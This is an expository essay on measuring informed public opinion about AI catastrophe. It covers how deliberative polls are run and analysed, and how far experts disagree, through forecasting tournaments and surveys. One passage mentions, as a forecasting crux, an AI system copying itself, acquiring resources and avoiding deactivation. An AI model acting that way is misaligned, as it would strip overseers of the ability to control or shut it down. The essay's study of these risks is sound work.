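# Measuring informed public opinion on AI catastrophe when the experts disagree

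## What deliberative methods try to measure

In a deliberative method, organisers recruit a group of ordinary people, usually by lottery, brief them on a public question, give them time to discuss it with one another and with experts, and then record what they think. Political scientists call such a group a mini-public. Universities, governments and broadcasters have convened mini-publics on crime, energy, constitutional reform and the behaviour of AI chatbots. All of them stem from dissatisfaction with ordinary opinion polls, which collect whatever answers people can give on the spot.

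Many people asked about extinction caused by artificial intelligence will be answering on the spot. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans are very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Earlier the same month, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults, on behalf of Politico, how great a risk AI posed to humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to the figure in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), although a person who answers "moderate risk" may not be very afraid. Neither poll can show how many respondents had thought about the question before being asked.

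Many respondents had probably not formed an opinion before they were asked. Even on AI's merits, an easier subject to have a view on than extinction, between 41 and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers in a nine-country survey, according to *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026). The research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023. It thought the topic was probably new to most of them and worried that such questions might collect "pseudo-opinions".

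American poll results from that spring varied widely. In a YouGov poll that gave no time frame, 44% called it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities asked about specific time frames and found that 9% thought it at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. When its respondents had to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Because these questions differ, a person with settled views could say yes to one and no to another, so the variation doesn't prove that respondents lacked settled views. But none of these percentages is enough on its own to show what Americans thought about AI and extinction.

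A better test is to ask the same people the same question twice. The political scientist Philip Converse studied people who had answered identical questions at two-year intervals. Their answers looked much as they would if a small group held fixed views and a far larger group answered at random. He called the random answers non-attitudes. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, in *Considered Opinions*, suspect that purely random answers are less common than opinions based on a little thought and information. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), an article from the team of Stanford political scientist James Fishkin, explains such opinions with Anthony Downs's idea of "rational ignorance": one person's view has so little effect on policy that the hours needed to form a good one are hard to justify.

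Some political scientists have argued that the ignorance is harmless, either because people use shortcuts to reach the preference they would hold if well informed, or because individual mistakes cancel out across a large sample. Luskin and colleagues reject both arguments, citing studies in which information shifted opinion, in individuals and in the aggregate. Both arguments look even weaker on AI extinction. Party loyalty, the easiest shortcut in politics, offers little guidance when 17% on the right and 17% on the left pick the gravest answer, as they did in the Politico poll. Mistakes cancel out only if they point in different directions, and a news story that pushes everybody the same way would bias a large sample as much as a small one. Public First ran its survey while warnings from current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were in the headlines.

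### A claim about a hypothetical public

Fishkin proposed deliberative polling in the *Atlantic Monthly* in August 1988, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of participatory projects. While an ordinary poll measures what the public thinks now, a deliberative poll tries to measure what it would think if it knew more and had thought harder. It gives a representative sample the information and time to reach a considered opinion. In the first deliberative poll, held in Manchester in April 1994, 301 people from a national random sample spent a weekend considering crime policy. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* puts the total so far at over 150.

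Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that a deliberative event produces a counterfactual claim. The claim is that if the whole population went through the same process, its opinions would end up distributed roughly as the participants' did. Part of this is ordinary statistical inference from a sample, which researchers can check by comparing the people who came with those who did not. The rest depends on whether the event met what Fishkin calls "good conditions", which researchers can't judge using sampling theory. For example, participants given a different briefing would represent a different hypothetical public. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* concedes that this part of the inference needs continual scrutiny.

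Stanford University describes the results more boldly, as "the conclusions the public would reach" with a better opportunity to learn and engage. This wording suggests that any fair process would lead to the same conclusions. That may be roughly true for a dispute over school funding, but it is much less obvious for AI catastrophe, where one honest expert might start with a probability of 1% and another with 50%.

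The political philosopher Cristina Lafont has raised a different worry, about the people who did not take part. If deliberation changes opinions a lot, most of the public disagrees with the result and has little reason to feel represented by it. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* replies that the result describes what the whole public, including those people, would think if it deliberated. This justifies the measurement, but it gives the people who did not take part little reason to accept a policy, since they have not heard the arguments and still hold their original views.

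### The formats and what each one yields

A deliberative poll surveys a representative sample before and after balanced briefing, small-group discussion and questions to competing experts. It measures the distribution of individual opinions at both points. Participants answer privately, and the organisers do not ask them to agree. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), whose platform hosts such polls online, describe in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* an exchange of viewpoints in which nobody has to reach consensus or convince anyone else. However, the questionnaire is fixed. Revel and Pénigaud object that participants can only choose among options that somebody else wrote, so a person who decides during the deliberation that a question is badly put must still pick one of the answers offered.

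DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* defines a citizens' assembly as a broadly representative group, selected by lottery, whose members learn and deliberate to find common ground and form collective recommendations. Smaller assemblies are often called citizens' juries or panels. Members write the recommendations in their own words, according to the OECD's *Deliberative Democracy Toolbox Overview*, and usually address them to a particular recipient. Chwalisz collected 289 cases for the OECD, comprising 763 separate juries or panels, and included only cases that a public authority had started and where decision makers had agreed to respond to the recommendations or act on them.

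An assembly produces written recommendations. These are often more useful than a table of percentages to a government that has to act, because people can agree on a policy while disagreeing about why it is needed. But this also makes it hard to infer members' beliefs from what they recommend. A recommendation to license advanced AI systems might come from members who think catastrophe is 1% likely, members who think it is 30% likely, or a mix of the two.

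The cheapest format has no group discussion. A survey firm shows each respondent some information or arguments and then asks for a choice, so the result is a set of individual choices. In 2023 YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development, and 69% supported a pause. Rethink Priorities mentioned only "some" leaders, added that others disagreed, and found 51% in support. The counterargument may not explain the whole drop, because a later YouGov version that also included a statement of opposition still found 60% in favour. Differences between the two samples and in the rest of the wording may matter as much. Even the versions that presented both sides gave respondents only about a sentence on each, which is too little to count as a briefing.

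In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans and had most of them discuss policy proposals one-on-one with an AI chatbot. The 65 proposals came from earlier deliberative polls, so the researchers could compare how opinions changed in each setting. On average, opinions tended to shift as they had in the polls, while a control group that chatted about travel showed no such pattern. However, the gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed in the polls but did not narrow after the chatbot conversations. A survey that people take individually can apparently reproduce some, but not all, of a deliberative poll's effects on opinion.

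### Probability, value and policy

Whatever the format, the result depends on the kind of question participants are asked. Some items on the Manchester questionnaire had a right answer, such as whether British courts could sentence a murderer to death. Three were what Luskin and colleagues call empirical premises, claims about how the world works that informed people still dispute, such as that prison makes people more likely to become hardened criminals. Others asked about values, and forty-nine asked about policy.

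A probability of AI catastrophe belongs with the empirical premises. Take a proposal close to one of the options in the Quinnipiac poll, that companies stop developing more powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. An organiser could ask participants any of the following:

- *Probability.* If development goes on unimpeded, how likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100?
- *Value.* Which is worse, a ten-year delay to the medical and economic benefits of AI, or an extra one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction?
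- *Policy.* Should the government order companies to stop?

Support for stopping AI development depends on both empirical beliefs and values. Let *p* be the probability of extinction if development continues and *q* the probability if it stops. Let *L* be how bad extinction would be and *C* how bad the delay would be. Someone who weighs expected losses will support the stop when (*p* − *q*)*L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* − *q* is greater than *C*/*L*. The ratio *C*/*L* is a value judgement, which AI experts can't supply. The difference *p* − *q* is empirical, and it includes a belief about whether a stop would work, which the probability question doesn't measure.

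Suppose two people agree on values, and both would accept the delay to remove a 0.5% chance of extinction. One puts the risk at 20% but expects other countries to carry on regardless, so that a stop would only bring it down to 19.8%. She opposes the stop. The other thinks the risk is 2% and that a stop would halve it, and he supports it. Her estimate is ten times his, and their votes are the reverse of what a reader of the first answer alone would guess. (Plenty of people don't reason by expected loss at all. Someone may hold that no company has the right to gamble with everybody's life at any odds, and for that person the estimate hardly matters.)

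Real surveys also show a gap between how much risk people see and what they want done about it. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of the sample saw such a risk but didn't choose a pause. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people at a Harvard book talk how likely they thought catastrophe was, how confident they were in that estimate, and whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 43% of the 89 people who completed both surveys put the probability below 40%, yet 93% agreed about the priority. So at least a third thought catastrophe less likely than not and still wanted reducing the risk to be a global priority. People who attend a talk about extinction from AI don't represent the public, but their answers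 show why perceived risk and support for action are bad proxies for each other.

Many polls don't clearly ask for any of the three. Rethink Priorities observed of an earlier survey that "concerned" can mean that a person thinks the outcome is probable, thinks it would be terrible, or worries about it a lot. Quinnipiac's 73% has the same ambiguity.

### Why AI catastrophe is a hard case

Luskin and colleagues asked most of their value questions only once, before the event, because they expected the answers to change little. If they were right, a briefing that changes policy preferences must do so largely by changing beliefs about how the world works. For AI, this makes the probability of catastrophe the most important question to track, and it is also the one organisers are least equipped to handle.

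Unlike a briefing on crime, which can include reconviction rates, a briefing on AI catastrophe can't include a past frequency, because humanity has no record of encounters with machines more capable than itself. Every estimate therefore rests on an argument about mechanisms or on an analogy that somebody will dispute.

A forecast for 2100 also can't be checked until long after the policy decisions it was meant to inform, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to check it. Survival would be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. A person who put the risk at 5% gave survival a 95% chance, compared with 50% for a person who put the risk at 50%, so survival to 2100 would favour the first forecast over the second by less than two to one.

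Deliberative polls have always relied on competing experts to brief participants. In Manchester, the experts could disagree about what prison does to people, but the size of the prison population was a matter of record. With AI, experts disagree about the central number, the probability of catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) opens with two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Participants would have to decide whom to believe without a track record on this question, and researchers would have no known answer against which to check those decisions.

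If a representative sample of citizens heard both men out, talked it over for a weekend, and gave a median estimate of 10%, that figure could be the public's informed opinion on AI catastrophe. It could also mostly reflect how much of each man's view the organisers happened to include in the briefing.

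## How a deliberative poll is run and its effect calculated

Every step of a deliberative poll, from recruitment to the second survey, can distort a figure like that 10%. The standard example of the method is America in One Room, which Stanford University, the non-profit Helena and the survey organisation NORC held at a resort near Dallas on 19–22 September 2019. Registered voters from all over the United States considered 47 proposals about immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

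### From recruitment to the second survey

Organisers begin by drawing a random sample. NORC used AmeriSpeak, its standing panel recruited from randomly selected American households. To make the sample resemble registered voters, it used stratified sampling, sorting panel members by age, gender, education, party and other characteristics and drawing at random within each category.

Many people refuse to join the panel, long before anyone invites them to a weekend in Texas. NORC (2020) gives the panel's recruitment response rate as 34%, so about two-thirds of the households it approached never joined. Some of those who join later leave the panel or don't complete a given survey. For an ordinary AmeriSpeak survey of teenagers, NORC (2025) reports a household recruitment rate of 26.3%, a retention rate of 78% and a completion rate of 50.1%, which multiply to an overall response rate of 10.3%.

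A deliberative poll requires much more of its participants than a questionnaire does. NORC randomly assigned its 2019 sample to a control group and a treatment group, whose members it could invite to Dallas. According to Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022), 2,741 people in the treatment group completed the first survey. Only 526 of them, about one in five, became participants, and NORC chose them from those willing to go. Stratified sampling can give such a group the right number of graduates or Republicans, but it can't include people who would never agree to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers. In a poll on AI catastrophe, people who already worry about AI, or who work with it, might be more likely to accept.

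Participants take the first survey before they see any of the material. People who stay at home take it too, so organisers can check whether those who attend already held different views. In 2019 there were some differences. For example, Republicans who went to Dallas rated their own party 67 on a "feeling thermometer", where a higher score means warmer feelings, while Republicans in the control group rated it 71. This gap could be due to chance. But if the Republicans who attended really were less attached to their party, they may also have been more likely to change their views than Republicans in general.

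The participants then get a briefing that sets out arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members hold opposing views has checked it. A lopsided briefing is a serious problem because nothing later in the procedure will reveal it. It sways the participants but not the controls, so its influence appears in the results as an effect of deliberation.

Next, organisers assign participants at random to small groups with trained moderators. The Dallas groups averaged about 13 people and stayed together throughout. They met seven times and discussed policy for more than ten hours, according to Schiavelli in *The Story of America in One Room*. The moderators tried to get every argument in the briefing discussed, gave no hint of their own opinions and never called for a show of hands. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried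 to influence the group. This suggests that open pressure was rare, though participants may not have noticed subtle influence. A persuasive participant can also sway a whole group, which affects the statistical analysis.

Each group also agrees on questions for the plenary sessions, where experts with competing views answer them in front of the whole sample. Dallas had ten plenaries, five with a pair of opposing policy experts and five with presidential candidates. Neutral fact-checkers answered further questions from the groups. Because everyone hears the same pair of experts on a topic, researchers can't separate the strength of an argument from the speaker's skill if one expert is the better speaker. This would matter a great deal if the experts were Yampolskiy and LeCun. Organisers could reduce the problem by having different experts from each side address different parts of the sample.

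Just before leaving, participants answer the original questions again in a confidential questionnaire. If people who dislike the event go home early, the second survey will describe only those who enjoyed it. In Dallas, few left early, and 523 of the 526 participants finished. The control group was harder to keep, with only 844 of 1,101 completing the second survey. *America in One Room*, from Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford, reports that a later follow-up about the election included 463 participants and 710 controls.

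The controls answered essentially the same questionnaire in about the same period. According to Participedia, they also received the briefing materials, but Fishkin and colleagues, who ran the study, say that they did not. Because the controls had not read the briefing, the difference between the groups shows the combined effect of all the influences on participants, including the reading, the discussion, the experts, the candidates and the press attention. If the controls had read it, the difference would show only what the weekend added. Separating the effect of reading from that of discussion requires a different experiment.

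### Net change, gross change and difference in differences

Suppose 40 of 100 participants support a proposal before deliberating and 55 support it afterwards. The *net change* is the difference between the two totals, 15 percentage points, which doesn't show how many people changed their minds. For example, 25 people may have come to support the proposal while 10 stopped supporting it. The *gross individual change* counts everyone who moved in either direction, so in this example it is 35%. When people answer on a scale, researchers can measure gross change as the average size of individual shifts, ignoring direction.

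Net and gross change can differ greatly. If half the participants in a poll on AI catastrophe raised their estimates by ten percentage points and the other half lowered theirs by ten, the net change would be zero even though every participant had changed their estimate. But a large gross change doesn't prove that people were thinking hard, since the random answerers in Converse's studies also changed their answers often.

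The 15-point net change can't all be credited to the deliberation either, because some of it might have happened anyway. Suppose support in the control group rose from 42% to 45% over the same period.

| | Before | After | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40% (T1) | 55% (T2) | +15 points |
| Controls | 42% (C1) | 45% (C2) | +3 points |

Researchers subtract the controls' change from the participants' change, a calculation known as *difference in differences*:

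(T2 − T1) − (C2 − C1) = (55 − 40) − (45 − 42) = 12 points

Comparing only the final figures would give 10 points, which is too low because the participants started 2 points behind. Counting only the participants' own change would give 15, which is too high if the events that moved the controls also moved the participants.

The subtraction removes three kinds of change, provided they affect both groups equally. News may shift opinion between the surveys. Answering a questionnaire may itself start people thinking about the subject. And people who give an extreme answer one day tend to give a milder one later, because the first answer was partly chance (regression to the mean). The estimate of 12 points is therefore correct only if support among participants would also have risen by 3 points without the event. No survey can check this directly, since nobody observes what the participants would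 have thought had they stayed at home.

In America in One Room, for example, Democrats who attended rated Republicans at 19.49 on the feeling thermometer before the event and 32.56 after it, a rise of 13.07 points. Among Democrats in the control group, the rating fell by 0.69, from 21.75 to 21.06. The estimated effect is the attendees' change minus the control group's, 13.07 − (−0.69), or 13.76 points. The same calculation gives 14.89 for Republicans' ratings of Democrats. The control groups' ratings barely changed in either case, so the correction makes little difference.

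Dropout could bias the estimated effect if the controls who left would have changed differently from those who stayed. In the constructed example, if 23% of the controls dropped out, as they did in 2019, and support among the rest rose by 3 points, support among the missing controls would have had to rise by about 54 points for the true effect to be zero, which is hard to believe. Small effects are much more vulnerable to dropout than large ones. If support among participants had risen by only 5 points, giving an estimated effect of 2, a rise of about 12 points among the missing controls would cancel it.

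### How small an effect a poll can detect

Even a perfectly run poll contains chance variation, because another random sample would have given slightly different answers. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically varies from sample to sample. If individual changes have a standard deviation of *s* in both groups, with *n* participants and *m* controls, then

standard error = *s* × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*)

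If a poll has 202 participants and 273 controls who answer on a scale from 0 to 10, and *s* is assumed to be 2.5, the standard error is 2.5 × √(1/202 + 1/273), or about 0.23. By the usual convention, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means about 0.45. A true effect of that size would reach significance only about half the time. The true effect would have to be about 0.65 for the poll to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

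The same arithmetic applies when people estimate the chance of AI catastrophe from 0 to 100%. If the changes in their estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the threshold is about 4.5 points. If a briefing raised the average estimate from 5% to 8%, the poll would probably not detect the rise, although a rise of that size could matter a lot for policy.

These figures are also slightly too optimistic, because the formula treats participants as independent. People who spend a weekend in the same room hear the same anecdotes and may be persuaded by the same person. Suppose the groups have 13 members and differences between groups account for 5% of the variation in people's changes. The variance of the participants' average then rises by a factor of 1 + (13 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.6. The standard error rises from 0.23 to about 0.27, and the threshold from 0.45 to 0.53.

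America in One Room was larger, with 523 participants and 844 controls. Again assuming a standard deviation of 2.5, the simple formula gives a threshold of about 0.27. But the poll's best-known results compare the two parties, and its participants included only 178 Democrats and 120 Republicans. The threshold for a change in the gap between them is about 0.58, before any comparison with controls. The published results roughly fit this. The gap narrowed by 0.56 on going beyond the Paris climate agreement, which was not statistically significant, and by a statistically significant 0.69 on committing to the agreement itself.

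### What changed in Dallas

Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on 26 of the 47 proposals, the ones that divided the parties most sharply. To qualify, a proposal needed at least 15% of Democrats at one end of the 0–10 scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, with most of those in each party who took a side leaning the same way as their extreme members. Some of the shifts were enormous:

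| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Give every child a government-funded bond that matures at 18 | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Reduce the number of refugees allowed to resettle | Republicans | 65% | 34% |

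These changes look somewhat larger as percentages than as average scores. Average Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home fell from 7.9 to 5.32 on the ten-point scale, while the percentage in favour halved because many people crossed the midpoint. A fall of 2.6 is still far too large to be sampling error. Democrats' average score on the child bond dropped by 3.3, apparently partly because they were concerned about the national debt.

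The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. The exceptions included a Green New Deal, on which the gap grew from 4.59 to 4.98 as Republicans became more opposed. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of the 22 movements as statistically significant, including the one on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, where the gap didn't shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour. In the comparison with the control group, 20 of the 26 movements were significant. Chance alone would be expected to produce one or two significant results in 26 tests at the usual 5% level.

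Opinions can move closer together without everyone settling on a compromise. Support for the Trans-Pacific Partnership rose in both parties, and support for the child bond fell in both. Participants moved to the right on economic questions and to the left on the other four topics. These results only partly support the suspicion that deliberation always pushes people in one political direction.

On all 26 proposals, Democrats and Republicans who had started at opposite ends of the scale moved towards each other. Some convergence was bound to appear even if the weekend had no effect, because a person who starts at 10 can only stay there or come down. Choosing the 26 proposals because the parties were far apart in the first survey creates a milder version of the same problem. Controls with extreme views had the same room to move, so comparing participants with them shows how much of the movement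 was automatic. The convergence among extreme partisans remained significant on all 26 proposals in that comparison.

Most of the changes in policy opinion did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a single left–right score. Ten months after the event, participants' scores had moved much of the way back to where they started, and the difference from the control group seemed to have disappeared. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a public consultation needs people's judgement while the arguments are fresh, and that some reversion is natural once people return to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter election campaign. This is a reasonable defence of using the second survey to advise a government, but a weaker one of claims about what a better-informed public would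 believe for years to come.

### Control groups that are missing or not randomly assigned

NORC assigned people to the treatment and control groups at random, but the comparison that Fishkin and colleagues published isn't fully randomised. The treatment group shrank from 2,741 people to the 526 who went to Dallas, while the control group still included people who would have turned down the invitation. Those who went may have been more curious about politics, or more willing to change their minds. Difference in differences removes a fixed gap between the groups, such as participants starting 2 points lower, but not a difference in how readily people in each group change their minds.

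Fishkin and colleagues checked for such differences. Participants and controls did not differ significantly at the start on five of seven questions about general political knowledge. They were also about equally likely to believe that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons. These results make it less likely that participants were unusually well informed or open-minded, although the groups did differ on two knowledge questions and the comparison covers only traits the survey measured.

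The problem is more serious for one of the study's most striking results. A year after the event, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points among controls. This comparison uses a single point in time, so the gap would include any earlier difference in political leaning between the groups. Fishkin and colleagues therefore built a statistical model from the controls' answers and used it to predict participants' votes from what they had said before the event, including their party and their opinions of both candidates. The predictions were accurate for most participants but underestimated support for Biden among those who had started slightly left of centre. A surplus of Democrats at the Dallas event can't easily explain this pattern, but an unmeasured trait that made people both accept the invitation and drift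 towards Biden could.

Organisers could preserve the random assignment by giving the second survey to everyone in the treatment group, including people who never attended, and comparing all of them with all of the controls. Including non-attendees dilutes the effect, however. If deliberation moves attendees by 12 points, and only 19% of the group attends, the whole group moves by about 2.3 points. Researchers can divide 2.3 by 0.19 to recover the 12, as long as the invitation had no effect on the people who stayed at home, but they need a very large sample to measure such a small difference precisely. In 2019 the second survey of the treatment group covered only those who had gone to Dallas.

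A cheaper solution is to find people who are willing to attend, hold a lottery for the places, and use the losers as controls. Because everyone in both groups would have agreed to attend and only chance would decide who deliberated, comparing them would give a trustworthy estimate of the effect on willing people. It wouldn't show how unwilling people, who may be most of the public, would have reacted.

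Other polls have drawn the control group as a separate sample. For the 2021 online poll on climate and energy, NORC selected 962 participants and 661 controls this way from its panel. It then weighted the answers, counting some people more heavily than others so that the two groups matched on known characteristics. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* reports that opinions on 22 of the 27 most polarised questions changed significantly compared with the controls, and that adjusting for age, education, income and other characteristics made little difference to the main findings. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as an interest in climate change.

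Without a control group, the reader has to guess how much opinion would have moved without the deliberation. Stanford University summarises several past polls with only a "before" and an "after" percentage. In South Korea in August 2011, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%. It would take dramatic news to move a whole country by 35 points in so short a time, so the deliberation probably caused much of that rise. A smaller change is harder to attribute to deliberation. In a European Union poll in June 2009, agreement that illegal immigrants should be eligible for national health care rose from 63% to 71%, and an outside event or answering the same questions twice might account for a good part of those 8 points. The same centre now publishes more complete figures for some polls. For example, the Deliberative Democracy Lab's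 *Results of America in One Room*, on a 2023 poll about democratic reform, compares changes in the treatment and control groups.

Opinion on AI may be especially likely to shift between the two surveys because the news changes so quickly. If the first survey had gone out before the Anthropic employees' warnings made headlines and the second after, researchers without a control group would have mistaken any alarm caused by the headlines for an effect of the deliberation.

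## How far experts disagree about AI catastrophe, and why

Yampolskiy and LeCun hold views at opposite extremes of the field, so an organiser who invited only them would give participants a poor idea of what other experts think. A fair briefing would have to convey how estimates vary between those extremes and what the disagreement is about. Surveys can show how estimates vary, but to find out why, researchers have had to bring opponents together and study their arguments.

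### Four months of argument in 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were domain experts, who work professionally on one of these risks, and the others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-run forecasts.

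Participants first made forecasts alone. They then argued in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, moved into mixed teams, and finally looked at another mixed team's forecasts and reasoning. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

The organisers could reward accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years, but they could not pay anyone for correctly forecasting human extinction. For long-run questions, they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would forecast. This gives people a reason to understand their opponents, but not necessarily to be right, because if everyone shared the same error, the prize would go to whoever predicted that error best.

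The median domain expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, nearly eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The relative gap was smaller for less extreme outcomes. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the results for all causes combined in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a short period, the figures were 20% and 9%. A briefing about extinction will therefore tend to show the two groups further apart, in relative terms, than a briefing about mass death.

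Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of discussion hardly changed either side's forecasts, which would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically. They suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions where they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. They note in support that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-run but not short-run forecasts, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

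However, extreme long-run forecasts are weak evidence of bias. Anyone who expects dangerous AI around 2050 should give an ordinary forecast for 2030 and a high one for 2100. The worried participants' misjudgement of other people's forecasts is stronger evidence, because it may mean they did not realise how unconvincing others found their arguments.

The tournament's experts were volunteers, and the organisers warned that these experts were not representative of their fields. Readers can also easily come across only one group's estimate. The introduction to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the tournament for a roughly 3% chance of extinction from AI, which is the experts' figure, but omits the superforecasters' 0.38%.

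### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute tested whether the two sides disagreed because they had not engaged seriously enough with each other. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who doubted that AI posed much risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about it. Staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and other people in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned group. Over eight weeks participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

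Both groups estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the project, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Argument explained little of even this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had started giving to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

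By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement. But the institute had chosen these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between them doesn't show how far apart experts are in general.

Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation on its own. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the concerned group's. On average over the possible answers, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage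 points to about 21.5.

A little arithmetic shows why cruxes close so little of the gap. Suppose a concerned expert puts catastrophe at 25%, and thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring development by 2030. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Her average future estimate is

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

which is where she started. It has to be, because if she expected to become less worried on average, she should be less worried already. The same is true of a sceptic. A question can therefore bring the two sides closer on average only if they also disagree about how it will turn out, and on many near-term questions they may not disagree enough.

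The groups agreed about some important things. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were also similar. When the institute asked about a range of bad outcomes over that period, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a large drop in human wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

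Rodriguez took this to mean that the sceptics mainly expect the danger to arrive later. That may be right, but the question both extended the time limit and added milder outcomes. A sceptic could think AI may well make most people miserable without ever killing everyone. Another result suggests that timing matters, at least for mass death. When the institute kept the date at 2100 but asked about more than 60% of humanity dying within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

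### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so a briefing written now would need newer figures. The table lists some by date. They can't be ranked by size because no two rows describe the same event, deadline and group of people.

| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | Median 10% |
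| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm from dangerous AI capabilities | Next five years | Mean 21.5% |
| 59 people working on existential risk, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Median 25% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years, if AI progress is slow | By 2100 | Median 2% |
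| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | The same catastrophe, if AI progress is rapid | By 2100 | Median 10% |

The research group AI Impacts carried out the survey of AI researchers, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. The group sent 19,874 invitations and analysed answers from 1,580 people, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. About 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

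In the 2023 round, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares note. A year later, the median had doubled to 10%, but the mean had risen only to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The spread of answers is more informative. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He points out that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but these researchers don't have one.

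Wording also affects experts' answers. The same researchers gave an even chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. Nobody has fully explained the 56-year difference, and it is a reason to doubt that these experts' probabilities of catastrophe are precise.

Saeri and colleagues conducted the late-2025 study using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, experts anonymously rated 24 risks, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. The experts included academics, government policymakers and risk managers at financial companies, according to MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The panel thought 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations took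 no new measures against AI risks. With pragmatic measures, it thought five would still be above 10%.

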